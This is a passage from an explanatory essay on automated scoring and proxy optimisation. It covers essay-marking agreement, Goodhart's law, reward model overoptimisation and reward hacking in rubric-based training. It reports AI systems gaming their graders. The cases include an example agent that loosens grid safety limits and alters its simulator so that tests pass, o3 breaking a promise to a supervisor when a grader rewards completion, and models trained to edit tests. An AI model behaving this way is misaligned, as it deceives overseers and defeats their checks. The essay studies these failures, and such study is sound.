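The two markers would agree with each other at only about 0.50. These happen to be almost exactly the averages Uto found for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. A standard language model trained on the marks reached 0.54 there, and a stronger system reached 0.69. For the American state essays, the perfect predictor's ceiling was 0.93 and the human-like ceiling 0.81. Two human markers agreed at 0.75, the standard model also reached 0.75, and a stronger system reached 0.82. (The stronger systems' tests differed slightly from Uto's, so the comparisons are approximate.)

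A machine can therefore agree with the average mark better than two markers agree with each other and still make more errors than either of them. In the ELLIPSE case, any agreement figure between 0.50 and 0.58 would fit that description. Developers have often presented agreement between humans as the limit, which makes their systems look closer to perfection than they are.

The remaining gap on ELLIPSE, from 0.69 to 0.82, reflects judgements that markers make consistently but the stronger system does not predict. Some of those judgements may concern argument, although they cannot be identified from the statistic.

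Reaching the ceiling would not prove that a machine measures good writing, because Uto's true score is an average of markers' scores and reflects their shared habits. He cautions that shared biases could also make the real ceiling lower than his formula suggests, since averaging two markers' scores does not remove an error they both make.

### Better than one marker, for different reasons

France Éducation international, which runs the TCF, had between 9 and 55 people mark each of 961 further essays. This gave Wilkens and colleagues an unusually good way to check a machine, because the marks of so many people are steadier than those of two. They trained eight kinds of system on the larger collection and tested them on these essays.

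Their best system combined a French language model with measured features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. It matched the large panel's level in 67% of cases, with a QWK of 0.92. Two markers picked at random from each essay's panel matched that level in 59% and 65% of cases, with QWKs of 0.88 and 0.89. The comparison slightly favoured the humans, since their marks had helped determine the panel's level. The researchers found no bias by gender, task or everyday language on these essays.

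By this standard, the machine marked better than a typical individual marker. But it did not seem to reach its marks in the same way. The researchers counted the language errors in 308 essays and compared them with the machine's marking mistakes. The results suggest that it relied heavily on spelling and other errors in individual words to recognise both beginners and writers at the highest level. Markers placed some badly spelled essays at B1, the third level, because the writing was fluent and the sentences well built, while the machine gave them A1. Another candidate consistently typed "è" for "e", perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could read the essay easily, but the machine could not handle it.

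The markers' reasons were most visible on the essays they disagreed about. The machine's levels for those essays still followed the measured language features, but the markers seemed to use other information as well. Wilkens and colleagues therefore expect humans and machines to work better together than either would alone. France Éducation international has begun to use an automated engine alongside its markers, who can notice off-topic answers that the engine cannot.

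### Language models that read the rubric

A general-purpose language model that marks from a rubric has access to the whole essay, not just ten features, so it could in principle respond to an argument. Researchers still judge it mostly by its agreement with human markers.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. Reported QWKs ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most studies found values above 0.30. The review does not calculate an overall average because the studies measured and reported agreement in different ways. Nearly half of the studies used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, so the low values are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. But the spread does show that a good result with one model on one exam does not guarantee a good result with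 another model or exam.

The way a model is asked to judge essays also affects how closely its marks match human ones. Kim and Jo had GPT-4 mark American school essays trait by trait with a rubric, and its average QWK with human markers was 0.57. When they instead asked it which of two essays was better and converted many such comparisons into marks, the average rose to 0.67. QWK between human markers was 0.73. The samples were small, roughly 30 essays per trait, but GPT-4's comparisons apparently contained information about the essays' relative quality that its rubric marks left out.

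Average agreement can also hide lower agreement on the answers that require the most judgement. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, compared GPT-4o's scores with those of four physics instructors on 20 handwritten exam answers. Overall, the model's scores agreed with the instructors' scores about as well as the instructors' scores agreed with one another. Agreement was highest for very good and very poor answers and lower for those in the middle, where a marker has to decide how much credit partial or ambiguous reasoning deserves.

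Language models can also give reasons for their marks, which allows a more direct comparison. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven models mark emails that 30 American students of Chinese had written in answer to an exam question. The models marked each email from 0 to 6 and explained the mark. GPT-4o had QWKs of 0.86 and 0.90 with the two human markers, whose QWK with each other was 0.87.

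The researchers then converted the written explanations into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar each model's explanations were to one marker's. The explanations were not most alike when the marks were identical, although they should have been if shared marks came from shared reasons. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when its mark matched the human's and 0.62 when the marks differed by a point. For OpenAI's o1, the averages were 0.60 and 0.61.

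With 30 essays and one marker's explanations, differences this small may not be meaningful. Two people can also express the same reason in different words. Tang and colleagues also caution that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached the mark.

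## How much worse does an omission become once something is optimised against the score?

The BABEL essays show that a scorer can agree closely with human markers on ordinary essays and still give high marks to nonsense produced to suit it. Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. It credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin.

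The law is a saying that doesn't specify how bad a measure becomes or how quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in existing cases does not establish that maximising one maximises the other. This doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful when optimised. Much depends on whether the optimiser chooses among existing cases or makes new ones.

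### Selecting cases and producing them

In the earlier two-trait example, the scholarship fund cares equally about ability and promise, but its machine measures only ability. If both traits follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, applicants with ability a have promise r × a on average. Therefore

average intended quality at ability a = (1 + r) × a

Suppose r = 0 and the fund picks applicants whose ability is 2 instead of 1. Their average intended quality rises from 1 to 2, while their average promise stays equal to the pool's. Even at r = −0.6, each extra unit of ability adds 0.4 to average intended quality. The fund misses some promising people, but stricter selection still gives it better students.

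Now suppose that students know the rule before they apply. Each divides a fixed number of free hours between coursework and an independent project that would develop their promise. Every hour they move from the project to coursework raises their score. Promise among the winners can fall below the old average, because applicants give up project time to win. The fund could not have predicted this from the correlation in past applications, since those students had no reason to shift their hours.

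The distinction is less sharp when the pool is very large, because it may contain cases as strange as any that someone would make on purpose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results that treat the score as the goal plus an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, most of the highest-scoring cases really are good. If extreme errors are more common, they increasingly account for the top scores, and further selection becomes useless or even lowers the goal. These results cover only particular families of distributions. The paper adds that nobody can tell in advance which situation applies, because nobody has written the true goal down. That is too pessimistic for essays, since an exam board can ask people to re-mark the ones with the highest scores.

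Training an AI system against a score produces many new cases for the scorer to judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data. For these outputs, the score can depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

### Omitted attributes fall to their floor

The student who gives up a project for coursework is trading one good thing for another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build a general model of such trades. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is better, but each uses up limited resources. A designer gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

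Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the finite attention of users and space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the score.

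The table below adapts the example by adding a floor of zero for every attribute. The system starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), which is worth 17, and follows one possible path, where revenue and engagement rise together while diversity and well-being shrink in proportion.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
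| Spare resources used up | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Highest total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 19.97 |
| Total back at 17 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 13.8 | 17 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 93 at the start, so the system can raise the first two attributes a little without taking anything from the others. This brings the total to about 18.5. The system then starts to take resources from diversity and well-being. At first the total keeps rising, because squaring means that a low attribute takes fewer resources to raise than a high one. It almost reaches 20, the highest value possible, which requires 5 of each attribute. After that, the total falls while the score keeps rising, so a company that watched only the score would see improvement throughout. Between the last two rows, the score rises by less than 0.4 and the total falls by almost 2.9.

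Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. Suppose the machine has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then be higher, so the original state was not the best one for the proxy. The machine can therefore settle only where every omitted attribute is at its floor. This holds however much people value an omitted attribute, so the machine will reduce it to its floor for even the smallest gain in the score.

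The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the total can't end below 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. A large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded for every u.) This can happen through diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue adds less value for the resources it uses while the losses elsewhere keep mattering. If the condition holds, the optimisation will end below any given level of value, however low, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If it fails, one can construct a proxy and a path along which the value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

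An essay can't contain less than no argument, so the damage from ignoring argument has a limit. Community well-being has much further to fall.

### Harm without an omission

The model covers only proxies that leave attributes out completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's (2026) objection that a proxy might instead respond to every attribute in a simplified way. The paper shows that such a proxy can also be catastrophic, and that even an almost entirely correct valuation can fail badly.

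One of their examples is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. A machine could match the first three values but assign 1 to the crash. If it optimises, it will choose the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a machine could value 99.9% of them correctly and still cause a disaster.

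Cross and colleagues prove that a single error is enough to make a machine's valuation dangerous whenever people regard no state as perfect. If people regard some states as perfect, the machine has to misjudge all of those and one more. A dangerous valuation can therefore pass a test of average agreement, though the theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a small error that training could plausibly produce. People often choose things for what they lead to, such as vegetables for health, and a model that learns from those choices may treat the means as valuable in itself. In the paper's example, a machine must pass through an unpleasant step worth −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned objective gives the step one-twentieth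 of the goal's reward and the wait is long enough, the machine scores highest under that objective by staying at the step for ever, which is the worst possible result for people.

### Updating the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for the problem they describe. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy leaves out. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 and 7, and the system would stop once it had used up the spare resources. The total would then be 18.5, better than 17 but short of 20. In practice, the machine would have to leave many things unchanged, and some of them are unknown.

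The other remedy is to change the proxy as the situation changes. An attribute's sensitivity is the value that people gain per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). It starts at 0.25 for both revenue and engagement, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. The designers were therefore right to start with revenue and engagement, since moving resources to them from the other attributes added value.

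Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value increases at every step if people always put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, let the machine optimise briefly, and then recheck the sensitivities. The guarantee lasts until an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy. On the path in the table, this happens when revenue, engagement and diversity are all at about 4.8 and the total is 19.95. To reach 20, people can combine the two remedies by putting both the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each step, while the machine leaves the others unchanged.

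The guarantee for updating alone requires that the machine lower an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy. Without this assumption, a machine could destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe decision would be to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check, and must not interfere with their attempts to change its target.

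In practice, people also need to know the state of the omitted attributes. If a company left out well-being because measuring it every day would cost too much, it could run a survey twice a year and adjust the target. The theorem is much less useful if nobody thought of well-being or nobody can measure it. The model treats the problem of finding the missing attribute as already solved.

### How much a safe target would have to contain

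Updating would be unnecessary if the designer could write a good enough target at the outset. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences such a target would need. In their model, the designer writes an objective once, and the objective scores outcomes, not actions. A very capable machine then learns how the world works and does whatever gives the highest expected score. The result counts as safe if its value to people is above a threshold. For this to happen,

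bits in the objective ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures attainability. It is the probability, averaged over the worlds the designer considers possible, that a machine which knew its world could bring about a particular outcome. (The formula uses the outcome for which this is highest.) D is a divergence, which measures how far the safety threshold lies from a baseline. The baseline is roughly the value that people could expect if the machine optimised an objective unrelated to their preferences. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

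D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits

If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the machine will be able to achieve. Identifying one safe outcome isn't much use if the machine almost certainly won't be able to achieve it, so the designer needs a list of them. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list has to contain about a million.

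But 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short book in plain text. Each time a person says which of two answers is better, they give at most one bit of information about their preferences, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million comparisons. That is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much bigger numbers in mind. An outcome in their main example is the whole future record of a software system, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The strength of their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which ones will be attainable.

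The formula also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Human values aren't independent in this way, since anyone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value but the values of different groups are independent. They argue that the number of bits needed may hardly fall, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. However, this still excludes general principles that apply across groups, such as a rule against endangering people. A designer who could state such principles might need far fewer bits than the formula gives.

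In one example, a utility company has an AI agent maintain the software for a power grid. The agent is scored on how few outages occur and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could rule out this trick once someone had noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance. An incompetent agent would be safer, because it could hardly get a change to the software accepted.

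### Limited optimisation

The same work contains a more encouraging theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, some proxy that can be specified with them, optimised by some amount, gives a better result than not using the machine's knowledge at all. The only condition is that some options that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others. In the recommender example, a score that ignored half of what people valued raised the total from 17 to nearly 20 before it did any harm. The theorem doesn't identify the right amount of optimisation or guarantee that every poor proxy can help.

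Developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a policy for moving too far from its starting point. Cross and colleagues also mention quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The scholarship fund could award its places by lottery among the top tenth of applicants. An applicant who found a way to get an absurdly high score would then have no advantage over the rest of that tenth.

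In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a language model's answers could be optimised against a scorer before the optimisation stopped being useful. The scorer was a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised against them in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy (the language model that writes the answers) produces n answers, and the researchers keep the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the policy itself to write answers that score higher.

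With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original policy, calculated as the square root of a standard divergence between the two. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

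The decline under best-of-n matters because the method only selects from the policy's ordinary answers. The policy is not trained against the scorer, yet a large enough set of its answers contains some that the scorer rates far too highly.

Random error alone can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would always rise with the reward model's score, only more slowly. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the model gives them higher scores even when extra length no longer helps.

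Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that training a new reward model at regular intervals would raise the final score, in line with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating, but they did not test this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

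Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far developers should optimise given the amount of data they have. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters for the true scores and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

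√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. The highest true scores in the experiments closely followed the predicted dependence on M. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

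Both sets of experiments probably understate the problem, because they treat a larger model's score as the true score. They measure the gap between a small scorer and the larger one, but not the gap between the larger one and what people want. If both scorers omit the same important consideration, the curves will not show it.

### Scorers that only mark

Neither theorem applies directly to a program that marks essays students have already handed in, because the program doesn't search for anything. The models become relevant once students and teachers start preparing for it.

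Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof applies only if lowering the omitted quality frees resources that can raise the score. Teaching writing sometimes meets this condition, since a lesson on rare vocabulary takes time from a lesson on reasoning. But learning to organise an essay may also improve its argument, so a student who aims only for organisation may get better at both.

Most students are also weak optimisers. They sit the exam once or twice, see few marks, and don't know how the program calculates them. Coaching schools are stronger because they can compare the results of many candidates over several years. But ETS can change e-rater between exams, as it did when it added detectors, so the target isn't fixed in the way Marklund and colleagues assume.

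The assumption that values are independent fits essays especially badly, because an examiner who has marked a hundred essays can judge the next one by comparison with them. The estimate of millions of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much information an essay scorer needs to contain.

More of the assumptions hold when developers use the same scorer to train a policy, even if the target is a written rubric. Answers have limited length, so including one thing can mean leaving out another. The target often stays fixed throughout a training run. The policy also makes far more attempts than any student and gets a score for each one. An agency that has found its scorer reliable on students' essays therefore has little evidence about how the scorer would perform in training.

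### Policies that aim at the grader

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the scorer deliberately, because the models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues later tested whether training can lead a policy to act on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a policy that tries to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want. The researchers told these policies apart by giving models false information.

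Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave. If each copy then wrote code in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the grader's preferences had more influence on the model than the users' did.

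The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

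Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

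Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one question of coding style, the grader's influence rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But they checked several other explanations, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for the increase. They also cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled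 episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

This tendency could make omissions more dangerous. A policy that responds to information about its grader can look for weaknesses in a scorer it was not trained on, whereas a policy that has only learned to write long answers exploits one weakness of one scorer. But the 9% figure also shows the benefit of a better target. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one did. The honesty of such a policy depends largely on whether the grader appears to reward it.

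## Does a longer and more precise rubric close the gap?

Open-ended questions, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer key that developers can use to check a policy's answers during training. Many developers now give each question its own rubric, which can be as long and detailed as they like. If a score is wrong because the rubric leaves out some considerations, adding them seems like the natural fix.

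### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each training question comes with a list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The policy writes several answers to the question, often 16, without seeing the rubric. A verifier, usually another language model, reads each answer and decides yes or no on every criterion. The weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies is its reward:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of listed faults avoided) / total weight

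Training then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats over thousands of questions.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first data sets built for this purpose. A sample question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the total requirement is 780 units, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

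Here are two invented replies. The short one reads, "The requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780. Give about 150 over the first four hours." The longer one lists the patient's blood values, says that the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment, does the same calculation and mentions the risk of overcorrection. It then recommends giving all 780 units within four hours.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply, safe dose | Longer reply, unsafe dose |
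|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 4 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the smaller dose | 3 | yes | no |
| Interprets the patient's deficit | 2 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes |
| Fault: gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | 1 | avoided | avoided |
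| Reward | 23 | 14/23 = 0.61 | 11/23 = 0.48 |

The rubric ranks the replies correctly, but by a small margin. A careless verifier could score both at 0.61 by crediting the longer reply for its calculation and overlooking that the fourth criterion also requires the smaller dose. The short reply could reach 1.00 with three more sentences, whether or not the doctor who asked needs them.

### Early results

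Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They used these rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with one whose judge simply marked each answer from 1 to 10. Rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best version had the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark, instead of adding up separate verdicts. A single list of general criteria for all questions did worse because it missed what each question required.

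Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a model write checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. To find criteria, the model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The researchers scored pairs of answers against these checklists and trained a policy to prefer the better one. Of the methods they tested, only this one improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On one benchmark, the share of requirements the policy met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%.

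The researchers also noticed early on that some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They therefore added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request without unnecessary material.

These results show that a rubric can be a better target than the score a judge gives without one. They are weaker evidence that a rubric captures everything important, because HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, which may omit the same things.

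### Errors by the verifier

An answer can get a high rubric score because the verifier wrongly marks criteria as met. It can also get one when every verdict is correct, if the rubric leaves out something the answer does badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate these two problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject they used a weak verifier for one run and a strong one for another. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had also used as their judge. On medical criteria, it matched the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the strong verifier,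 GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, the share rose over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low, because a single dissenting panel member was enough to keep a criterion out of the count.

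When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier and larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters), the share of wrongly credited criteria again rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provided a test outside the training data. The score of the policy trained against the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against the strong verifier ended at 0.316. Training against the weak verifier therefore still improved the policy on this test, but stopping halfway would have improved it more.

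The researchers had language models describe and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, like the careless verifier in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or just the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

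In all three failures, the verifier doesn't hold the answer to the exact wording of a criterion. A more precise rubric therefore helps little if the verifier can't enforce it, and a criterion with more conditions gives a poor verifier more to overlook. Splitting compound criteria should help with the partial matches. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes how experts write rubrics for training, warns that a rule of one test per criterion makes the reward worse if taken literally, and recommends making each criterion the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

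### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no verifier. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer, word by word, with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

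gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs the gap closely followed the reward that the panel would have given, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of that reward's peak. The training verifier's scores were highest at or near the end of every run, so with the weak verifier they did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

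The same measurements suggest that the policy mostly lacked knowledge of the criteria, not the ability to meet them. Before any training, it earned 0.75 from the panel on medical questions when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38.

Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal an omission from the rubric because it measures the policy's behaviour against answers written to satisfy that rubric.

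### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy trained on medical questions with the strong verifier and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions. The same three judges, working without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities and gave an overall mark, all on a scale from 1 to 7:

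| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A bad verifier can't be the main explanation, since the panel itself favoured the trained model when it applied the rubric. The quality of the verifier still mattered. In a separate comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one, and in science it fell about a fifth as much.

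The prompt for the judges without the rubric listed the five qualities in the table, told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. This is in effect a short rubric that favours the untrained model's style. The large drop in concision is partly a result of asking about concision. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because anyone commissioning medical answers would require them to be accurate.

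The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. With ties left out, judges applying the doctors' criteria preferred the trained model on 68% of them, while judges without those criteria preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the policy had not trained on those criteria, and the judges without a rubric didn't see them, so the criteria can't explain why the answers had deteriorated less. One likely reason is that training lengthened the answers less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times the length of the untrained model's, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical questions.

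### Things to include and ways to go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that weight was for specific statements, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy, and the rest was for mentioning topics, listing items, adding safety advice or adopting a certain style. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried only 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. An answer that met every criterion of the first kind and failed every criterion of the second would still score at least 0.90.

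Over the training run, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety advice, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can earn much of that credit by ending its answers with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as satisfying the criterion without any real reasoning about safety.

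The researchers also compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Longer answers tended to satisfy more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but did no better or worse on absence criteria. Answers that satisfied more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong was no higher, so the extra errors apparently came from making many more claims.

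This imbalance is understandable, since someone with a good reference answer can turn each of its facts into a criterion but can't use it to predict which errors, digressions or overconfident claims a future answer will contain. A question may have ten facts worth mentioning, but someone could write any number of false or irrelevant things about it.

Instead of listing individual errors, a rubric writer can add a general criterion, such as requiring that the answer contain no incorrect medical statements. The verifier then has to find the errors without a list. A yes-or-no verdict also treats one small error the same as ten serious ones, so once a policy's answer fails the criterion, further mistakes add no penalty.

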